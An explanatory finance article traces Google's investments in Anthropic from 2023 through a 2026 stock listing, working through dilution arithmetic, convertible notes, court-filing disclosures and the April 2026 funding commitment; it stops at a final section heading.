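# How Google's Stake in Anthropic Grew, from 2023 to the April 2026 Commitment

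## What does it mean for Google to own part of Anthropic?

Google is a large minority shareholder in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. It first invested in 2023 and has added to its holding several times since. Google held 13.4% of Anthropic on 19 November 2026, when the company's stock began trading on the Nasdaq. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes that figure from the final prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

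Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021. Two of them, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, are its chief executive and president. Its revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, and was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Stockholders have a claim on Anthropic's profits, but because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors may lawfully weigh other interests against profit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

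Google is the main subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed holding company with revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from Google's advertising. Google LLC buys the Anthropic shares, and the gains and losses on them appear in Alphabet's accounts. Google develops the Gemini models, which it sells to many of the same business customers that Anthropic wants for Claude. It also rents out computing power through its cloud business, for which it designs its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Anthropic is a very big customer of that business and, Lichtenberg reports, has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google's cloud arm also resells Claude and keeps a fee on each sale.

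Google is financing a rival. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A likely motive is that much of Anthropic's spending flows back to Google. In March 2025 reporters found in court filings that Google held 14% of Anthropic, for which it had paid more than $3 billion. By November 2026, according to Lichtenberg's figures, Google had paid in about $23 billion before the listing and about $10 billion more in a private placement, a sale of shares to chosen investors outside the public offering. Its total investment had grown roughly tenfold, while its percentage stake had fallen slightly. Google may invest more, because in April 2026 it committed $10 billion in cash and up to $30 billion on conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*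 (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie the conditional money to revenue targets.

### Which shares count

A stake is the percentage of a company's shares that one holder owns. The holder's number of shares is usually easy to find. Most of the confusion comes from the total, because there is more than one defensible way to count a company's shares.

The narrow way to count a company's shares is to include only those it has already issued. The fully diluted count adds every share that would exist if all outstanding promises of stock were fulfilled. Employees hold options and awards that will turn into shares later, and lenders may hold convertible notes, which are loans that become shares on agreed terms instead of being repaid in cash. Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) also includes the whole pool of shares set aside for employees, even those the company has not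 yet granted.

Google's percentage of Anthropic depends heavily on which shares are counted. Its 1.77 billion shares are 13.4% of the company, which implies about 13.2 billion shares in issue. Amazon, the other big cloud investor, holds convertible notes as well as stock, and Lichtenberg says full conversion would raise its holding from 1.94 billion shares to 3.48 billion. (Amazon cannot convert all its notes at present, because the terms allow conversion only while its stake is at or below 12%.) Full conversion would raise the total to about 14.7 billion shares and reduce Google's stake to 12%, though Google would still hold the same number of shares. *Fortune*'s $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic implies a still larger count, about 18 billion shares at the offer price of $83. Google's present shares are just under 10% of that number. All three percentages describe the same holding on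 the same day, so figures from different years are comparable only if they use the same count.

### Preferred and non-voting stock

Private companies usually sell investors preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary, or common, stock lacks. One is a liquidation preference, the right to be paid before other shareholders if the company is sold or wound up (US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2024). Holders can generally convert preferred shares into common ones, and the fully diluted share count treats them as already converted.

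That assumption overstates the value of the common stock. *Venture Capital 101. Capitalization table and post-money valuation*, by the finance professor Ilya Strebulaev, describes an invented company whose investor pays $10 million for 25%, leaving the founders with 75%. If someone then buys the whole company for less than $10 million, the investor gets all the money and the founders get nothing. The founders get their full 75% only if the price is above $40 million.

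Since the listing, all of Google's shares have been Class N stock, which has full economic rights but generally no vote, and is held mainly by Anthropic's strategic business partners. The Class A shares that the public bought carry one vote each. The two classes are otherwise identical, except that a Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Google therefore cannot vote its shares, but such a buyer generally could. This is a good reason to value the holding at the ordinary market price, and the buyers in the private placement seem to have agreed. Anthropic (2026) announced that Google and six other companies had paid $83 for each Class N share, the same price the public paid for Class A.

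### What new money does to a percentage

When a company raises money by issuing shares, it first agrees with the investors on what it is worth. The pre-money valuation is the company's value before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation adds the new money. Confusing the two can give the wrong figure for an investor's stake. In an SEC example, an investor offers $250,000 at a valuation of $1 million. If the $1 million is pre-money, the company is worth $1.25 million afterwards and the investor owns 20%. If it is post-money, the investor owns 25%.

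The first formula follows directly. An investor who puts in new money *I* at a post-money valuation *V* gets

*percentage bought* = *I* / *V*

Everyone who already owned shares now owns the same number out of a larger total. This is dilution, and it takes the same proportion from each of them. If the new investor has *I*/*V* of the company, the earlier holders together have what is left, so each earlier holder's stake becomes

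*new percentage* = *old percentage* × (1 − *I* / *V*)

A hypothetical company has 80 million fully diluted shares, and an early investor owns 8 million of them, or 10%. A new investor offers $200 million at a pre-money valuation of $800 million, which makes the post-money valuation $1 billion and the new stake 20%. The share price is the pre-money valuation divided by the fully diluted share count, according to Wilson Sonsini's *How do you calculate Series A price per share?* (the law firm also advised Anthropic on its listing), so each share costs $10. The new investor's $200 million buys 20 million new shares, bringing the total to 100 million, and the early investor's 8 million shares are now 8% of the company. The formula gives the same answer: 10% × (1 − 0.2) = 8%. A second round on the same terms would multiply the early investor's stake by 0.8 again, leaving 6.4%.

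An early investor who wants to stay at 10% has to buy 10% of the new shares, which in this case costs $20 million. The investor has to do this in every round, and the cost grows with the size of the round. Anthropic's rounds have been enormous.

In the November 2026 listing, for example, Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion from new shares in the public offering and $26 billion from the private placement, or $117.6 billion altogether. A holder with a 13.4% stake would have had to buy nearly $16 billion of those shares to keep its percentage level. Google bought about $10 billion, which at $83 a share is about 120 million shares, or 0.9% of the company. Its percentage therefore fell, even though it paid more than three times what its whole 14% stake had cost by early 2025.

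A change of plan in the last days before the listing also lowered Google's percentage, though by less. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported the projection in the preliminary filing, which put Google's stake 0.3 percentage points above the final figure. On 17 November Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at between $70 and $78. It ended up offering 980 million at $83, not counting another 147 million that the underwriting banks had the option to buy. One would expect Google's percentage to fall when more new shares were on sale and each of its dollars bought fewer of them.

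The second formula has two limits that matter for the years before the listing. It covers only the shares sold in the round, so holders are diluted by more than *I*/*V* if the company also gives stock awards to employees or its lenders convert their notes into shares. It also applies only to new shares. In Anthropic's offering, existing stockholders sold 23.6 million of their own shares to the public, which did not dilute anyone.

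### Money, percentage and value

News reports on Google and Anthropic quote how much Google has invested, what percentage it owns, and what the holding is worth, often in one sentence. These are separate measures, and the invented company shows how much they can diverge. Suppose the early investor paid $20 million for its 8 million shares, and the share price in the round before the new one was $5.

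| Position of the early investor | Money invested | Percentage owned | Value of the holding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new round, at $5 a share | $20 million | 10% | $40 million |
| After the round at $10, having bought nothing | $20 million | 8% | $80 million |
| After the round at $10, having bought 2 million new shares | $40 million | 10% | $100 million |
| Having bought nothing, after a further round of 25 million shares at $4 | $20 million | 6.4% | $32 million |

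If an investor sits out the first round, their percentage falls by a fifth while the value of their stake doubles. An investor who takes part keeps the same percentage but has to double their total investment. In the last line, the company has done badly, and the stake's percentage and value have both fallen though the amount invested has not changed.

Google's position is closest to the third line. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion post-money, so Google's 14% would have been worth about $8.6 billion. This estimate is crude because the valuation and the percentage may not use the same share count. In November 2026 Google's shares were worth about $147 billion at the offer price. Over those twenty months, the money Google had invested grew about tenfold and the value of its stake about seventeenfold, while its percentage fell by roughly half a point.

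Value is the least certain of the three numbers, at least for a private company. A post-money valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, and the newest shares are normally preferred stock with the best protections. *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) valued each class of share at 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double it. Pre-listing estimates of what Google's stake was worth, including the $8.6 billion above, could be too high for the same reason.

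A stock market price removes that problem, though it changes every day. Anthropic's shares closed at $97 on their first day of trading, $14 above the offer price. That added about $25 billion to the value of Google's holding, although Google had invested no more money and still owned 13.4%.

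## How did Google put more than $3 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025?

Google made its early investments in Anthropic under four agreements. The first was for about $300 million, which the press reported in early 2023. Google then committed up to $2 billion in October 2023 and made another investment of about $1 billion in January 2025. The fourth agreement was a $750 million convertible note, which the companies agreed to in 2023 and Google was due to fund in September 2025. The four agreements total between $3.3 billion and $4.15 billion, depending mainly on whether the note was part of the $2 billion or an addition to it.

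Google kept the details of its stake secret, so most of the figures come from press leaks and from court filings that reporters obtained in March 2025. The list below shows the sums that became public this way.

| Amount | What Google got | First report | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About $300 million | Shares, about 10% of the company | February 2023 | Press accounts in 2026 give the same figure |
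| $500 million at once | Unclear | October 2023 | Court filings: more than $2 billion in 2023 |
| $1.5 billion later | Unclear | October 2023 | Same filings, but no payment dates |
| About $1 billion | Unclear | January 2025 | Court filings: more than $3 billion in total by March 2025 |
| $750 million, due September 2025 | Convertible note | March 2025 | No Google note among those still convertible after the November 2026 listing |

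### The first $300 million

Anthropic needed a new backer at the end of 2022. Coinspeaker's *Google Invests $300M in AI Firm Previously Backed by Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that $530 million of the $580 million Anthropic raised that April came from Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his former business associates. Anthropic planned to spend the money on large-scale infrastructure for experiments on AI models. After FTX collapsed in November, these investors could not invest more, and FTX's creditors might claim their shares in Anthropic.

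The *Financial Times* broke the news of Google's first investment in Anthropic in early February 2023. ETCentric's *Google’s Investment in Anthropic Heats Up the AI Arms Race* (2023), which summarises that report, dates the deal to late 2022. Anthropic was then spending heavily on computing power, and Google was hurrying to avoid falling behind OpenAI. It is not known whether FTX's collapse prompted the deal.

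FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares to other investors in 2024. The proceeds went to the estate, so Anthropic had to find money for computing elsewhere. The sale did not dilute Google's stake because it involved only existing shares.

Early reports differ on how much Google paid. A Bloomberg story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) put the investment at almost $400 million, citing one person familiar with the deal. The *Financial Times* reported $300 million, which has become the standard figure. Quartz (2026) still used it and put the stake at roughly 10%.

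The reported 10% stake is also hard to reconcile with the reported valuation. Fortune (2023) combined the 10% from the *Financial Times* with a *New York Times* report that the deal could value Anthropic at roughly $5 billion. If $300 million bought 10%, the company was worth $3 billion after the investment. At $5 billion, $300 million would have bought only 6%, and Bloomberg's $400 million would have bought 8%. The figures may differ because Google and Anthropic set their price in late 2022 and the $5 billion referred to a later sale of shares. The 10% is best treated as a rough figure.

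Sources differ even on the date of Google's initial $300 million investment. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*, puts it in April 2023, two months after the first press reports. The dates would be consistent if the companies signed in 2022 and Google paid the following spring, but this is a guess.

A cloud agreement came with the investment. Anthropic announced in the same week that Google Cloud was its "preferred cloud provider", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would work with Google to scale up its systems in the coming months. Data Center Dynamics described the contract as exclusive, but Bloomberg's source said that Anthropic had no obligation to spend the investment on Google's cloud services. The contract was probably not exclusive, or at least not for long, because by the autumn Anthropic had promised to train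 new models on Amazon's cloud.

### Amazon's deal and Google's $2 billion

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic on 25 September 2023, according to the data service Kando. That was more than three times the highest estimate of what Google had paid. It was the first part of a $4 billion commitment. In return, Anthropic agreed to train future models on Amazon Web Services, the largest rival of Google's cloud business.

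Google's next deal came within weeks. *Anthropic Cultivates Alternatives*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says Google invested $500 million up front and would add $1.5 billion over an unspecified period. Google had therefore paid only a quarter of the $2 billion reported in headlines. Anthropic agreed to use Google's cloud infrastructure.

With both Amazon and Google as shareholders, Anthropic could buy computing power from two competing suppliers that each stood to gain if it did well. *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic* (2025), the *New York Times* article that revealed the court filings, reports that Anthropic had worked to avoid being owned or dominated by any single technology company. Having two large shareholders made that easier than having only one.

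Google's position was less comfortable, because it was now helping to fund a competitor that had promised much of its work to Amazon. Chris Nicholson, an investor with Page One Ventures, told the *Times* that Google was rich enough to back several competing AI companies. Like Amazon, Google would recover some of the money through Anthropic's cloud bills.

### The January 2025 investment and the convertible note

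In January 2025 the press reported that Google was investing about $1 billion more in Anthropic. The court filings support this indirectly. According to the *Times*, Google had invested more than $2 billion in 2023 and more than $3 billion in total by March 2025. The difference of about $1 billion is consistent with the January report, but it is a rough estimate because either amount could exceed the stated figure by several hundred million dollars.

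The same filings revealed the $750 million convertible note, which Google and Anthropic had agreed to in 2023 but Google was not due to fund until September 2025. Data Center Dynamics also listed the $750 million separately from the $3 billion Google had already invested.

Google very probably did pay, though the published accounts do not date the payment or the conversion into shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Google's holding at the listing came partly from converted notes. This does not confirm the payment, because those notes could date from Google's 2026 deal with Anthropic, which also involved notes. Alphabet (2026) disclosed in its second-quarter accounts that it had promised a private company future funding "in the form of notes receivable or equity".

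The 14% figure for Google's stake came from the court documents of early 2025, months before Google was due to fund the note. Fortune (2026) called the 14% "straight equity" in June 2026, but this doesn't show that the note had already become shares.

Better evidence comes from what was still outstanding when Anthropic went public. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses the final prospectus to list everything that could still turn into new shares: employee options and stock awards, shares held back from acquisitions, an obligation to match donations, and Amazon's remaining notes. The list includes no note held by Google, so by 19 November 2026 the $750 million note had become shares, Anthropic had repaid it, or Google had never funded it. Repayment is unlikely, because a lender who can choose shares in a company whose value is rising fast has little reason to take cash.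 It would also have been odd for Google to walk away from an agreement made at a much lower valuation while committing billions more. Most likely, Google funded the note on schedule or close to it, and the note converted at some point in the fourteen months before the listing.

The ownership cap may have affected the timing. In March 2025 Google held 14% of Anthropic, and its contract limited it to 15%. At that month's valuation of $61.5 billion, $750 million was worth about 1.2% of the company. Allowing for the slight dilution of its existing shares, Google would have held 15.04%. A conversion price below the March 2025 price would have raised its stake further. Google might then have had to wait until Anthropic issued enough shares to other investors to make room. Amazon was in that position at the listing, when its own 12% limit stopped it from converting all its notes.

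### Adding up the payments

Two totals are plausible, depending on how the note relates to the $2 billion commitment of October 2023. Google agreed to both the note and the commitment in 2023, and both involved money it would pay later.

| | Note was part of the $2 billion | Note was separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First investment | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| October 2023 commitment | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
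| January 2025 investment | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Convertible note | Already counted | $0.75 billion |
| Total by the end of 2025 | $3.3 billion | $4.05 billion |

Both totals assume that by the end of 2025 Google had paid everything it had promised. Using Bloomberg's figure of almost $400 million for the first investment raises each total by up to $0.1 billion, which gives the upper limit of $4.15 billion.

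The higher total fits the *Times* article better. Google had not yet funded the $750 million note in March 2025. If the note was part of the $2 billion commitment, Google could have paid at most $1.25 billion of that commitment by then, bringing all its payments to about $2.55 billion. But the *Times* reported more than $3 billion and called the $750 million "additional".

This argument only works if "invested" means "paid", and the *Times* may have used the word more loosely. It wrote that Amazon had invested $4 billion in 2023 and another $4 billion in 2024. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), citing Amazon's accounts, reports that Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, so it was still paying in late 2025. The *Times* was evidently counting some of Amazon's promises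 as investments. If it did the same for Google, its "more than $3 billion" could include money that Google had not yet paid, and the lower total is possible again.

Roytburg's figures point to the lower total. She wrote in July 2026 that Google's investment had grown to $13.3 billion, which leaves $3.3 billion after subtracting the $10 billion in cash that Google committed in April. That is exactly the sum in the left-hand column. It is also what anyone would get by adding up the three amounts in the earlier headlines, so it may not be independent evidence. (Lichtenberg's figure of about $23 billion by the listing is much higher, but nearly all of that difference must concern money from 2026.)

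Alphabet's accounts do not settle the question because they do not list Anthropic separately. They give a single figure for the original cost of most of Alphabet's shareholdings in private companies, $28.4 billion at the end of 2025. About $4 billion seems somewhat more likely than $3.3 billion, because the *Times* based its article on the filings themselves and treated the note as additional.

It is even harder to say when Google paid each part. The October 2023 report counts only the first $500 million as paid, leaving $1.5 billion. The first investment, the $500 million and the January 2025 money add up to only $1.8 billion or $1.9 billion. If the *Times* total refers to payments, Google must also have paid at least $1.1 billion or $1.2 billion of the remaining $1.5 billion by March 2025.

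### Amazon's $8 billion

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic over the same period. Google's total was between 41% and 52% of that, depending on which estimate is right. Google received shares for its first investment, while Amazon lent all of its money through convertible notes and became a shareholder only as the notes converted.

Amazon's Anthropic notes had fixed conversion prices, which protected it from later increases in the company's valuation. According to Technopolis News, notes from the 2023 deal convert at about $2.09 a share and notes from the 2024 deal at about $5.05. The public paid $83 a share in November 2026. When the court filings came out in March 2025, Data Center Dynamics suggested that Amazon might not have a larger stake than Google, despite having invested more, because it had come in later. This was a reasonable guess, since Anthropic's valuation had risen and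 a dollar invested later would normally buy less of the company.

Just before the listing, Amazon still held $6.2 billion of these notes, which Cape Fear Advisors reports could convert into 1.84 billion shares at an average of $3.37 each. A rough estimate is that $2.2 billion of the remaining notes were convertible at $2.09 and $4.0 billion at $5.05, which would produce about that many shares. Amazon had therefore probably converted $1.8 billion of its first $4 billion and none of its second $4 billion.

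Those unconverted notes alone entitled Amazon to more shares than Google owned. Google had 1.65 billion shares before it bought more in the private placement, including any it had received for its much larger investments in 2026. At the offer price, the shares Amazon could get from the notes were worth about $152.8 billion, nearly 25 times what it had lent.

Google's note may also have converted at a low price, but that price is unknown. At the $2.09 a share that Amazon got in 2023, the $750 million note would have converted into about 359 million shares, more than a fifth of Google's holding before the private placement. At $5.05, it would have converted into about 149 million, or 9% of that holding. At the offer price, Google would have received only 9 million shares.

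## Where does the 14% figure come from, and what did it measure?

The 14% figure comes from Anthropic's court filings in the US government's lawsuit against Google over its dominance of internet search. The government had won, and in early 2025 the two sides were arguing about remedies, one of which could have forced Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic asked the court to let it take part, and it had to describe the stake to argue against a sale. *The New York Times* reported the details on 11 March 2025.

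The *Times* rounded the figure to a whole number and didn't give its date or explain which shares it counted. Depending on the date and the shares counted, Google's fully diluted stake after Anthropic's March 2025 funding round could have been from about 12% to 14%.

### How the figure became public

Anthropic filed its request on 14 February 2025. The docket for *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, lists two versions of Anthropic's brief and of a supporting declaration by co-founder Tom Brown, one redacted for the public and one complete and under seal. The public version showed that Google owned a minority of the company, could not vote its shares, had no board seat and had no exclusive claim to Anthropic's products, according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025).

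MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* reports that Anthropic told the judge, Amit Mehta, that a forced and hurried sale of Google's stake could depress Anthropic's market value and make it harder to raise capital. Anthropic therefore had a reason to stress how little control the stake gave Google, but no obvious reason to get the percentage wrong.

Anthropic's law firm then sent the *Times* an unredacted copy. The newspaper had been arguing for greater public access to the case, but it did not say whether the firm meant to disclose the percentage. Siegler, in *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*, assumed, with apparent surprise, that the disclosure was deliberate. That would have been odd, because Anthropic's request to keep the full version sealed was still pending. Mehta granted the request on 3 April, three weeks after the article made the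 number public, so the passage it came from stayed sealed.

On the same day Mehta refused to let Anthropic take part in the case, so the government never questioned Brown about his evidence. The government had told the court that it would need to question him and see more of Anthropic's documents before it could respond properly, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*. Google declined to discuss the financial terms with the *Times*, and Anthropic declined to comment. The 14% figure therefore rests only on the *Times*'s reading of Anthropic's filings, which is still fairly good evidence because Anthropic knows who owns its shares.

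### The original 15% cap

According to *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic*, Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. It had no voting rights, no board seats and no right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

Google's stake was originally capped at 15%, and the 2026 deal set a limit of 14.99% for the shares issued under it. Because the original cap was a percentage, it did not fix how much money Google could invest. If Google owned exactly 14% just after the March 2025 round, it could have bought about $720 million of new shares at that round's price before reaching 15%. Each time Anthropic sold stock to other investors, Google's percentage fell and it had room to buy again. Each percentage point also became more expensive as Anthropic's valuation rose. Google could therefore invest many times its original $3 billion without exceeding the cap.

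It is unclear when the companies agreed to the cap. Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic* dates it to 2023 and says Google planned to use the $750 million convertible note to reach the 15% maximum. The *Times* dates the note to 2023 but gives no date for the cap. The note would have taken Google almost exactly to 15% at the March 2025 price, but this is probably a coincidence rather than support for Thurrott's account, because the companies could not have known in 2023 what Anthropic would be worth two years later.

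### Why $3 billion had become $8.6 billion

Siegler multiplied 14% by Anthropic's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion and got $8.61 billion, nearly three times the $3 billion Google had paid. At that valuation, $3 billion would have bought only 4.9% of the company. The 14% figure is plausible only if Google bought most of its shares at much lower prices, which it did, since about two-thirds of its investment dated from its 2023 deals.

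Very little of the gain came from the January 2025 investment. If Google paid close to the March price, that $1 billion was still worth about $1 billion, or 1.6% of Anthropic. The remaining 12.4%, worth about $7.6 billion, came from the roughly $2 billion Google invested in 2023, which had almost quadrupled in value.

Anthropic's valuation had risen faster, from roughly $5 billion in early 2023 to $61.5 billion, or about twelvefold. Some difference is to be expected, because part of the rise in a company's valuation is new money from investors, which doesn't raise the price of existing shares. Google also made most of its 2023 investment in the autumn or later, presumably at higher prices than it paid for its first shares.

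At a post-money valuation of $5 billion, the $2 billion that Google committed in October 2023 would have bought 40% of Anthropic, far above the cap. So either the price was much higher, or Google did not receive shares for all of the money. Google may have paid in instalments as the price rose. It may also have held some of the investment as notes that had not yet become shares, in which case the 14% might not include everything Google had paid for.

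The filings also contain weak evidence for the 14% figure. According to the *Times*, Anthropic wrote that Google's investment was worth a "significant amount more" than Anthropic's latest funding round, which raised $3.5 billion. A 14% stake would have been worth $8.6 billion, about two and a half times as much, but a 10% stake would have been worth $6.2 billion and would also fit the description.

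### Before or after the March 2025 round?

The 14% probably describes Anthropic before the round. Anthropic filed the sealed documents on 14 February and closed the round in March. The *Times* also says that Anthropic filed the papers it saw before the Justice Department softened its proposal, which happened on 7 March. If Google bought none of the new shares, the round diluted its stake to

14% × (1 − 3.5 / 61.5) = 13.2%

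and its holding was worth $8.1 billion instead of $8.6 billion.

If Anthropic was already comparing Google's stake with the new round in February, its lawyers could instead have given a percentage that allowed for that round. This seems less likely, because a company would normally tell a court its shareholders' current holdings.

The date also affects how far Google's stake was below the cap. If Google started from 13.2%, converting the $750 million note at the March price would have raised its stake to only about 14.3%, so it would not have needed to wait for other investors to dilute its stake first.

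### Did it count convertible notes?

The 14% almost certainly left out Google's own $750 million note, which Google had not yet funded.

Amazon's notes matter more because, if the 14% was a share of the stock Anthropic had already issued, it left out the shares Amazon could still claim by converting them, and the fully diluted figure would be lower. There is no public count of Anthropic's shares for early 2025, but the listing gives a sense of the effect's size. In November 2026, full conversion of Amazon's remaining notes would have reduced Google's stake by about a tenth, from 13.4% to 12%. The same reduction would turn 14% into 12.5%. Employee options and stock awards would lower it further.

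This affects the stake's value, because a percentage applied to a post-money valuation should normally be fully diluted. The table shows the possible results, using the November 2026 reduction for Amazon's notes and ignoring employee stock.

| What the 14% measured | Fully diluted stake after the March 2025 round | Value at $61.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All potential shares, after the round | 14% | $8.6 billion |
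| All potential shares, before the round | 13.2% | $8.1 billion |
| Issued shares only, after the round | 12.5% | $7.7 billion |
| Issued shares only, before the round | 11.8% | $7.3 billion |

The filing date makes the second and fourth rows the most likely, but it is hard to choose between them without the text of the filings. Even in the fourth row, the holding was worth more than twice the roughly $3 billion Google had paid, so Google had almost certainly made a large gain.

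### How an old percentage stayed in use

Press reports were already using an outdated percentage before the *Times* article appeared. In January 2025, THE Journal's *Google Reportedly Investing $1 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic* put Google's stake at 10% and attributed it to $2 billion of earlier investments. But that figure was reported in early 2023 for the first $300 million alone. GZERO Media's *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI* still used it after the government dropped that attempt in March.

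Later reports reused the 14% figure in a similar way. News stories about the April 2026 commitment gave it as the size of Google's existing stake. On 4 May 2026 the technology blogger John Gruber quoted the *Times* article at length and applied its percentage to a valuation of $380 billion. Gruber (2026) got "a little north of $50 billion" and compared that with an assumed investment of $4 billion. A month later *Fortune* valued the stake at roughly $135 billion, using Anthropic's new valuation of $965 billion, and at $140 billion if the company went public at $1 trillion. Both figures are 14% of the corresponding valuation.

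By then Anthropic had sold a great deal of new stock. It raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, and $30 billion at $380 billion in February 2026. If Google had bought none of those shares and received none in other ways, its stake would have fallen from 14% to

14% × (1 − 13 / 183) × (1 − 30 / 380) = 12.0%

or to 11.3% if it started from 13.2%. At Gruber's $380 billion valuation, the stake would have been worth between $43 billion and $46 billion.

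Google was also adding to its holding, or about to. It may have converted the $750 million note by then, and Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reports that it committed $10 billion in April at a $350 billion valuation. *Fortune* mentioned that commitment in the same article but did not adjust the 14%. The actual percentage in mid-2026 depended on how many shares Google had bought and how many Anthropic had issued to everyone else, and neither number was public.

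As long as the 15% cap applied to Google's whole holding, the 14% estimate could be too low by at most one percentage point, but it could be too high by several. One percentage point of Anthropic was worth about $0.6 billion in March 2025 and $9.65 billion at the valuation *Fortune* used, so the same percentage error meant a much larger dollar error in the value of Google's stake.

Google held 13.4% at the listing, close to the old figure of 14%. But it had invested roughly $30 billion more since the *Times* article, and without that money its stake would have been well below 14%. Comparing a 14% stake at 2026 prices with the $3 billion or $4 billion Google had paid by 2025 therefore exaggerates its return.

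## What exactly did Google commit in April 2026?

Google promised Anthropic $10 billion in cash immediately and up to $30 billion more by the end of 2030. Anthropic announced the deal on 24 April 2026, but the two companies had signed it in March. Google used the first $10 billion to buy preferred shares, almost certainly at the price investors had paid in Anthropic's February funding round. The other $30 billion depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, which it has kept secret, and on conditions in some of its computing contracts. Google will probably pay a more recent, higher price for any shares it buys with that money.

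### The price of the first $10 billion

Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported the terms on the day of the announcement. Google would invest $10 billion at a $350 billion valuation, and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets. It would also support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity, reported at five gigawatts.

The $350 billion figure was the pre-money valuation in the February round, when Anthropic raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Both valuations are based on the same share price. Because Anthropic already had the $30 billion by April, it was worth $380 billion at February's share price before Google added anything.

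If $350 billion was instead the pre-money valuation for Google's own investment, Google paid about 8% less per share than the February investors. That is unlikely given the name of the stock. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought Series G-2 non-voting preferred shares. February's round was Series G, so Google's purchase looks like an extension of that round at the same price.

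### Was it a bargain?

By late April, investors were reportedly offering to buy into Anthropic at $800 billion or more. At that valuation, the shares Google got for $10 billion would have cost about $21 billion, so on paper Google got a discount of about $11 billion. (Comparing $800 billion with $350 billion gives a price of nearly $23 billion, but this leaves out the money Anthropic raised in February.)

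Google probably got most of the discount because it agreed to the deal weeks before the announcement. Alphabet's first-quarter accounts (Alphabet, 2026) list a $10 billion commitment to a future private investment, plus $30 billion that depended on milestones, as of 31 March. They don't name the company, but the sums match the Anthropic deal exactly. Three months earlier, Alphabet's commitments of this kind totaled only $1.1 billion. So Google had agreed to the deal at least three weeks before the announcement, when February's price was at most two months old. It is unclear how much more other investors would have paid in March.

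Amazon's deal fits this explanation less well. Amazon bought the same Series G-2 shares under an agreement it signed in April, so Anthropic was still selling at the February price weeks after it had signed with Google. Amazon may also have settled its price earlier, or Anthropic may have been reluctant to offer one of its two main cloud suppliers worse terms than the other, but both explanations are guesses.

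Anthropic's next round strongly suggests that the $800 billion figure was a realistic alternative, even though investors who will pay a very high price for a billion or two of stock won't necessarily buy $40 billion of it. On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, or $900 billion pre-money. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, so other investors put in about $50 billion, at more than twice the price per share that Google had paid a few weeks earlier.

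Google's $10 billion of shares were worth roughly $23 billion at the May price. At February's share price, Anthropic was worth $380 billion, or $395 billion including the $15 billion of shares that Google and Amazon bought at that price in the spring. The May investors valued those same shares at $900 billion, 2.3 times as much. The true multiple was probably a little lower, because Anthropic also issued stock to employees in the meantime.

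Anthropic may have accepted the low share price partly because Google was offering scarce computing capacity as well as cash. On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027.

Anthropic also got the right to call on another $30 billion later, and a company might sell some shares cheaply in exchange for that. At the end of June, when $20 billion of this commitment was outstanding, Alphabet recorded it as a liability of $457 million. The right may have been worth more to Anthropic in March, before the May round gave it so much other money, but it would have had to be worth over twenty times Alphabet's June figure to account for an $11 billion discount.

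Google probably agreed in March to a fairly ordinary price, which had become a bargain by the time it was made public.

### The contracts behind the headline

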